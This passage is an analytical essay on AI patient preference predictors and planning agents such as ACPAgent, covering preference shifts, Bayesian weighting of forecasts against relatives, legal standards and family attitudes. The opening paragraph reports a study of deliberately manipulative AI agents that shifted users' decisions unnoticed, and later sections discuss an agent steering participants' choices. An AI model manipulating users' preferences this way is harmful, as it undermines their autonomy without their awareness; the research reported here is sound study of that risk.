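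Language models can also persuade through conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. After talking to manipulative agents, participants rated the best option lower and the harmful options higher. They still rated these agents about as sound and informative as other participants rated a neutral one. The researchers had designed the agents to manipulate, so the experiment shows that a planning tool with the wrong goal could change its users' preferences, and that they might not notice. It doesn't show that training for accuracy would produce such a goal.

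### ACPAgent: who was training whom?

The study by Sim and colleagues comes closest to the medical case. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained ACPAgent, a prototype built on the language model GPT-4o, to speak for them if they lost capacity. They chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then they decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasoning only after answering. Their reactions went into the prompt for the next round.

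The reported 86.7% agreement refers to 65 of 75 decisions, not to 13 of 15 people. In 56 cases (75%), the recommendation matched the choice the participant had already made. In nine more, it was the opposite of that choice, but the participant accepted it after reading the explanation. The agent's apparent accuracy rose by 12 percentage points after people saw its answers, slightly more than in the example of the 100 patients. According to the study's table of decisions, giving the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the original choices.

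In the scenario of a patient left bedbound by chemotherapy, four people who had declined resuscitation accepted the agent's recommendation to have it. They may have had good reasons, such as seeing from the agent's arguments that they had overlooked a goal. They may also have been polite, or impressed by fluent prose. Sim and colleagues describe the influence as going both ways, and two participants responded to a disagreement by revising their stated preferences for the next round.

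Several participants felt that the agent had captured what they wanted. One said once she had entered her priorities and outlook on life, "it managed to capture that". Another, who found it hard to speak for herself, said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". The agent may have put an existing feeling into words, or she may have adopted the feeling because it was well phrased. She might not be able to tell which, especially if she had no settled view beforehand.

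Other comments were about steering. One woman said that "the bot was training me to do the ACP [advance care planning] properly". She meant this as praise, because the questions had prompted useful thoughts. But she also noticed that the agent had once recommended resuscitation after she had indicated she would refuse it, and said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. Two men had nearly the opposite complaint. One said that it "just followed what I want", and the other found it too agreeable and wanted it more critical.

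These requests are hard to satisfy together. An agent has to challenge people to help them find their mistakes, but if it argues well, it may replace their views with its own. The display also matters. One participant disliked the yes or no answer and suggested showing 60% for yes and 40% for no. That would express uncertainty more accurately, but the experiments on ratings suggest that a precise percentage may also influence people more.

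### Penalising the shift

Developers could estimate how much a system changes people's preferences and train it to change them less. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They specify "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, rather than trying to define bad ones, and penalise a recommender for departing from the safe shifts.

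Their two baselines are the preferences users started with and the preferences users would have developed if the system had shown them random items, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. The training objective is an equally weighted sum of how well the chosen items suit users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random items.

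In a simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one spot where their choices were easier to predict. Adding the penalties had these effects:

| How well the chosen items suit … | Engagement only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| the preferences they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
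| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher total is unsurprising, since the second recommender was trained to raise it. The drop in engagement of about 30% is more informative. A company might find that hard to accept, though a hospital has no reason to want engagement. Carroll and colleagues also set up the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways.

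Neither baseline transfers easily to a planning tool. A person who learns that a tracheostomy can be temporary may have a good reason to change her mind, and penalizing shifts from her initial preference would make the tool less likely to tell her. A baseline of random medical advice would be worse. A better comparison would be with people who get the same facts and scenarios but no forecast. Somebody would still have to decide which facts to include and how to word them, and the experiments with advance directives showed how much a form can affect people's choices.

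A simpler protection is to record each person's answer before showing the forecast, and to use only that answer for scoring and retraining. The crude model would then still score 60%, however many patients it persuaded, and ACPAgent would score 75% instead of 87%. Developers could also run a trial in which a model makes forecasts that no patient, relative or doctor sees. An ethics committee could check this, and it seems enough to allow some research with patients, though it wouldn't be the general proof that Sharadin wants.

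Relying on answers a tool hasn't influenced works less well the longer a person uses the tool. ACPAgent's users gave their second answer after reading its reasoning about the first, so only their answers to the first scenario were free of its influence. Someone who had consulted such an agent for ten years would have to go back to her earliest answers to find any it hadn't affected, and she might have changed her mind since for reasons of her own.

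## How much weight should a prediction carry in a treatment decision?

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a woman in intensive care would refuse a tracheostomy, but her daughter thinks she would accept it. Her doctors can treat both the prediction and the daughter's opinion as evidence of what the woman would choose, and decide how much weight to give each without having to declare either one right.

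In *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, Makins (2024) argues that much of the philosophical dispute over predictors comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. On this view, three prominent objections count only against letting a predictor make the decision alone, and they support using it as evidence. That seems right, but doctors still need to know how strong the evidence is.

### Adding up the evidence

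Suppose 600 of every 1,000 patients like her would refuse, and the model is right 70% of the time, both for those who would refuse and for those who would accept. It would correctly predict refusal for 420 of the 600 and wrongly predict it for 120 of the other 400. Of the 540 patients predicted to refuse, 420, or 78%, would actually refuse.

The daughter's opinion lowers that figure. Suppose relatives are right 68% of the time, again whichever way the patient would choose. If we asked the relatives of those 540 patients, they would wrongly say "accept" for about 134 of the 420 who would refuse, and rightly say it for about 82 of the 120 who would accept. So when the forecast is refusal and the relative says "accept", about 134 of 216 patients, or 62%, would refuse.

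Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds of refusal = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.32 / 0.68) ≈ 1.65

The fractions represent the base rate (how common refusal is among similar patients), the forecast and the daughter's opinion. Odds of 1.65 to 1 equal a 62% chance of refusal. Because the model and the daughter are about equally reliable, they nearly cancel out, and the doctors end up close to the 60% they started with. The forecast still made a difference, since without it the daughter's opinion would have lowered the chance of refusal to 41%.

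### How the calculation can go wrong

A single accuracy score isn't enough for this calculation. A second model might be right about 90% of the patients who would refuse but only 40% of those who would accept. With 600 refusers and 400 accepters, it would also be right 70% of the time overall. But it would predict refusal for 780 patients, of whom only 540 would refuse, so its prediction raises the chance that a patient would refuse only from 60% to 69%.

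Multiplying the fractions also assumes that, among patients who would make the same choice, relatives are no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. That may be false. If the mother always complained about being looked after but would have put up with it to stay alive, her complaints could mislead both the model and her daughter.

Shared mistakes matter most when the predictor and the daughter agree. Suppose the daughter had also expected a refusal. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right about 48% of patients, and the chance of refusal would be 88%. If they were both right about 60% of patients, with the same individual accuracies, the chance of refusal would be only 80%. When they disagree, the same change raises the chance of refusal only from 62% to 65%.

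Sharadin suggests that when reasonable predictors give conflicting forecasts, doctors should weigh them equally and treat each as independent evidence. This is fairer than picking one arbitrarily, but two models trained on the same survey are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 60% of patients refuse a treatment, and two models both forecast that a particular patient will refuse. Each model is right for 70% of patients who refuse and 70% of those who accept. Doctors who treated the forecasts as independent would put the chance of refusal at 89%. If the second model nearly always repeats the first, the chance should be about 78%, which is the estimate from the first model alone.

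Doctors could also count the base rate twice. Suppose the model gives the patient a 70% chance of refusing and is well calibrated for patients like her. That 70% already reflects how often similar patients refuse, so the doctors should start from it and lower it to 52% to account for the daughter's disagreement. If they factored in the base rate again, they would get 62%. The mistake is easy to make because "the model is right 70% of the time" sounds so similar to "she has a 70% chance of refusing." A daughter who expects a refusal may also count the base rate again, if part of her reason is that most people her mother's age wouldn't want the operation.

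### When one mistake is worse than the other

A 62% chance that she would refuse doesn't settle whether to operate, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let p be the chance that she would refuse. Let W be how bad it is to withhold the operation from someone who would have accepted, and G how bad it is to give it to someone who would have refused. Withholding has the lower expected cost only if

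(1 − p) × W < p × G, which means p > W / (W + G)

If wrongly withholding is three times as bad as wrongly operating, the doctors should withhold only if p is above 75%.

| What the doctors have | Chance she would refuse | Decision if the mistakes are equally bad | Decision if wrongly withholding is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 60% | Withhold | Operate |
| Forecast of refusal, no relative | 78% | Withhold | Withhold |
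| Daughter expects acceptance, no forecast | 41% | Operate | Operate |
| Daughter expects acceptance, forecast of refusal | 62% | Withhold | Operate |
| Daughter expects refusal, no forecast | 76% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Daughter expects refusal, forecast of acceptance | 58% | Withhold | Operate |
| Daughter expects refusal, forecast of refusal | 88% | Withhold | Withhold |

In the last column, the forecast can change the decision if the daughter expects her mother to refuse the operation, but not if she expects her to accept. To outweigh the daughter's opinion, the model would have to be right more than 81% of the time to change the decision from operating to withholding, but only about 52% of the time to change it from withholding to operating. If there is no relative to ask, a model that is right 70% of the time is enough to change the decision from operating to withholding.

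Researchers have disagreed about how accurate a predictor has to be. Earp and colleagues originally thought that a P4 would be useful if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Biller-Andorno and colleagues replied that a model used to question surrogates' judgements or resolve disputes among them should clearly outperform them. On these figures, the required accuracy depends on which way the prediction would change the decision. A model that is no more accurate than relatives can be worth consulting if its mistakes differ from theirs, but doctors shouldn't let someone die against a relative's advice because of its prediction.

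### What the calculation leaves out

The 78% and the 62% are the chances that she would say no, but she might say no to a treatment she would accept on reflection. Suppose a careful explanation would change the minds of one in five patients who would refuse and one in ten who would accept. A 78% chance that she would refuse then becomes a 65% chance that refusal is her considered preference, which is below the 75% threshold.

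The accuracy figures are also averages over other families. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, put surrogates' accuracy in hypothetical scenarios at 54% to 68%. If this daughter were right only 54% of the time, her disagreement would lower the chance of refusal from 78% to 75%, which is almost exactly the doctors' threshold. But if she had talked with her mother about breathing tubes the month before, her view would deserve much more weight than the average relative's.

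The factor of three is only an example, and a hospital shouldn't use the same factor for everyone. A tracheostomy would be a grave wrong to a patient with a lifelong conviction against being kept alive by machines, and a smaller one to a patient who was merely reluctant. So doctors need to know how much the patient would mind, and they can't learn that from a prediction that she would refuse.

A third option may be to perform the tracheostomy, agree with the daughter to review it after some weeks, and stop the ventilator if her mother's prospects turn out to be poor. Her mother might also recover enough to decide for herself. A trial like this would reduce the harm of wrongly operating. If it halved that harm, wrongly withholding the operation would be six times as bad as wrongly operating, instead of three times, and the threshold would rise to 86%.

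The calculation wouldn't apply if she had signed a valid refusal of this operation, because the refusal would be a decision and not just evidence of what she wanted.

### What the law requires

In 1983 a car accident left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. Her parents asked a Missouri state hospital to stop her tube feeding, and the staff refused without a court's approval. A former housemate reported that, about a year before the accident, Cruzan had said she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable". The state's highest court found these remarks unreliable and required "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set that standard.

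The majority's reasoning resembles the threshold calculation. A stricter standard of proof puts more of the risk of error on the side that must meet it, and the majority thought Missouri could put more of that risk on those who wanted to end treatment. If the courts wrongly keep a patient alive, new evidence of her wishes may still turn up, or medicine may advance, but nobody can correct a mistaken decision to let her die. The dissenters weighed the two errors differently, and even Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote that patients treated against their wishes may feel "captive of the machinery".

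The US Supreme Court didn't translate "clear and convincing" into a percentage, and a high percentage might not be enough. It quoted a New York court's definition, which requires evidence that the patient had "a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like these. A 95% forecast based on the woman's age and religion wouldn't show that she had made that commitment. A P4 might lead her family to messages in which she expressed it, but then the messages would be the evidence. Even Cruzan's own remarks didn't meet the standard, partly because they didn't mention withdrawing treatment or tube feeding.

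The justices allowed states to use this standard but didn't require it, so states can accept less rigorous proof of a patient's wishes, according to LSU Law's account of the ruling. A forecast could therefore carry more weight in some states than in others. *Cruzan* also gives families no constitutional right to have their substituted judgment followed, so the daughter might face the same demand for proof.

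In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes best interests the standard, and the patient's preferences are part of that standard. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant written statement she made when she had capacity. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision, and other factors she would probably have considered. Where practicable and appropriate, they must consult people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare.

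A doctor could reasonably use a prediction as evidence of the patient's beliefs and values, particularly if the model's output included the reasons for it. But the Act doesn't require the doctor to follow the prediction, because what the patient would have chosen is only one of the things the doctor has to weigh. The Act also forbids anyone to decide a person's best interests merely on the basis of her age or appearance. A doctor who withheld treatment solely because a model had predicted refusal from the patient's age would come very close to breaking that rule.

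The Act also requires the doctor to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. This supports waiting or a trial of treatment, options that the simple threshold calculation omits. A valid advance decision to refuse treatment falls under separate provisions, so doctors don't simply add it to the other evidence about her best interests.

German law is closer to substituted judgment. If a patient has no living will, or hers doesn't fit her situation, her representative must establish her presumed will from "concrete indications", according to *Living will*, an explanation by the German bioethics centre DRZE. These include her earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values. A P4 that found such statements would fit this rule better than a model that used only similar people's survey answers. It seems doubtful that a population forecast could count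 as a concrete indication, though it might prompt the family to look for one.

A forecast could also affect who decides. Custodians represent people who can't manage their own affairs. According to a leaflet from the Amtsgericht Blumenthal, a local court in Bremen, a custodian generally needs the court's approval to refuse a medically advisable treatment if the patient might die without it, unless the attending doctors agree that the patient would want to refuse. Suppose the daughter were the custodian and wanted to refuse, but the model predicted that her mother would accept. If the forecast made the doctors doubt the daughter, the case would go to court, even though nobody had treated the forecast as binding.

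Both *Cruzan* and the English Act predate the proposal for a patient preference predictor, so lawyers have to apply them by analogy. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 publications on the ethics of such tools and calls for research on their legal implications.

### What patients and relatives want

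Most patients seem to like the idea of a predictor. In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, 1,169 people considered what they would want if a car accident left them unable to decide. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% would want a predictor involved in the decision and 15.2% would not. Supporters hoped it would make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted, or make the decision easier for their relatives.

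Surrogates have good reason to want help. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which a third of those who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder. Among those who made end-of-life decisions, nearly 82% did. Offering surrogates emotional support or more frequent meetings with doctors hasn't reliably reduced this distress.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Of these, 21 would moderately or strongly support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman who had long made decisions for her husband said a predictor would be a road map that would spare her from starting with a blank page. Another participant quoted a grandmother's advice that "two heads are better than one".

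The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Participants also worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny people expensive care, or that it might be biased against minority groups. More than half of the participants were African American, and Howard and colleagues note that African Americans report more suspicion that health systems restrict their treatment. The worry about expensive care is reasonable because withholding treatment can save a hospital money, and for that reason the hospital shouldn't decide alone how bad each kind of mistake is.

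Supporters of the idea still disagreed with patients about who should be in charge. Howard and colleagues report that surrogates generally thought they should decide how to make the decision, including whether to consult a predictor, while patients wanted their own preferences to govern the process. Neither group had used a working predictor, and people who say one should be involved might give it a great deal of weight or very little. But if the woman had said while competent that she wanted a predictor used, it is hard to see why her daughter's dislike of the idea should prevail.

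Doctors are more hesitant. Benzinger and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 German anaesthesiologists and 200 internists. According to Earp and colleagues' summary of the results, doctors worried that they wouldn't be able to explain a prediction and that patients would lose their individuality. They also saw possible benefits, including greater objectivity, less bias and time saved.

### Where a predictor could fit

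The most widely supported use of a prediction is to inform the surrogate's decision. In *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*, Bravo and Bernier analysed 65 publications and supported developing predictors, provided that hospitals use them to support human decisions and not replace them. Earp and colleagues add that disagreeing with the model could prompt surrogates to explain their reasons. A daughter might realise that she had been thinking about what she could bear rather than what her mother would want. Or she might remember something missing from the records that gives the doctors good reason to discount the prediction.

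A hospital could give the forecast more influence by making it a soft default, where doctors propose the predicted treatment and the daughter can object. This might relieve her if she had no idea what her mother wanted. But in the experiment with advance directives, around a third of patients seemed to choose whatever option the form had already marked. If surrogates did the same, a default would give the forecast far more weight than a 70% model justifies, and those who went along with it would add no independent evidence of what the patient wanted.

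Patients with no relatives or friends have the most to gain from a predictor and the least protection from its mistakes. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way of approximating these patients' preferences, but they acknowledge that the patients are especially vulnerable and that hospitals would need safeguards. Safeguards matter because, in the table, a forecast of refusal was enough to change the decision from operating to withholding surgery when there was no relative's opinion. For these patients, a hospital could let a forecast count towards treatment by default but require an independent advocate to review any decision to withhold treatment because of a forecast. The advocate would partly make up for the absence of a relative, but wouldn't know the patient either.

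Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors in best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. They argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, which would be valuable even if population data were never an acceptable basis for substituted judgment. They call this role a "safe harbour" in which developers could test the technology with less controversy.

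This suits English law well, and the five surrogates who decided by best interests might have had more use for a predictor than they thought. If most people like the patient find a treatment intolerable, that is some evidence that it would be bad for her, whether or not it shows what she would have chosen. But a doctor who thinks survival with a severe disability isn't worthwhile could use a forecast based on healthy people's answers to support that view, although healthy people often misjudge such lives. The predictor would also need to forecast something relevant to best interests, such as how patients in her condition fare, and not just the answer she would have given.

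Other proposals would use the technology before the patient loses capacity. *Beyond presumed autonomy*, by Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, describes a living will that a person prepares with the help of a P4. While still competent, the person would consent to using the P4 and check that the document matched their values. The doctors would then have the person's own decision, whose authority doesn't depend on how accurate the P4 is.

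Funer and Hempeler call for more investment in digital tools for advance care planning. They accept that predictors could help when a patient has left no guidance, but argue that following wishes she has deliberately expressed respects her autonomy more robustly than following even a very accurate prediction.

Earp and colleagues agree that an up-to-date directive would be ideal, but point out that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write one. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influenced decisions at the end of life or made care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a good reason not to rely on planning alone, and the assisted living will could fail in the same way if doctors don't find it or can't apply it. Planning tools come too late for the woman in intensive care, but they could reduce the number of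 patients in her position.

### Would anyone dare to disagree with the forecast?

Most supporters of predictors want them to advise, but hospitals might not use them that way. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a mother in intensive care with respiratory failure, sepsis and brain damage. Her kidneys are beginning to fail, and her children don't think she would benefit from dialysis. The algorithm recommends it, partly because of cheerful Facebook posts from three years ago. Her children have seen her decline since then, and know that she liked to appear happy to her friends.

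The children have better evidence than the model, but they may still find it hard to disregard its prediction. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues argue that a direct, numerical answer appeals to people facing a painful choice. They also point out that courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests when both are available. If doctors came to see a P4 as the ultimate form of substituted judgment, they might feel legally or morally bound to follow it, even when they and the family thought something else would be better for the patient.

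In some places, the law doesn't require doctors to follow a forecast of what a patient would have chosen. A forecast might not meet Missouri's standard of proof, and an English doctor must consider much more than what the patient would have chosen. But a hospital's lawyers might still advise staff to follow the forecast, because doctors who depart from a recorded one would have to defend themselves if the family complained.

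In reply, Earp and colleagues propose that using a P4 should be optional. If the patient is known to have wanted it, the default should be to use it; otherwise, families should have a say in whether and how to use it. Families who used it would receive counselling about how it works, and the family and medical team would remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues add that doctors and families already have to give each other reasons when they disagree, so a forecast wouldn't create that burden.

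An anonymous reviewer of Earp and colleagues' paper objected that even if a P4 were entirely voluntary, surrogates might feel obliged to use it, especially if staff became distressed when treatment seemed to depart from a patient's preferences. The reviewer added that once hospitals had adopted it, its influence might spread in ways that were hard to measure. Earp and colleagues printed the objection and accept that this could happen. They recommend starting with small, carefully controlled studies that record whether people feel pressure to defer to the model, before any widespread use.

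Those studies seem necessary, because making a tool optional doesn't remove the pressure to use it. A daughter who declines to see the forecast may worry that she is ignoring her mother's wishes. If she sees it and disagrees, she has to justify departing from it. The hospital could make this easier by first asking for her opinion and reasons and writing them down. That would also keep her judgement independent of the forecast, as the calculation requires. The doctors could then show her the forecast and the model's error rate for patients like her mother, and explain what evidence would change the decision. If the model is 70% accurate and wrongly withholding surgery is three times as bad as wrongly operating, they could truthfully tell her that the forecast of refusal wasn't strong enough to outweigh what she had told them.
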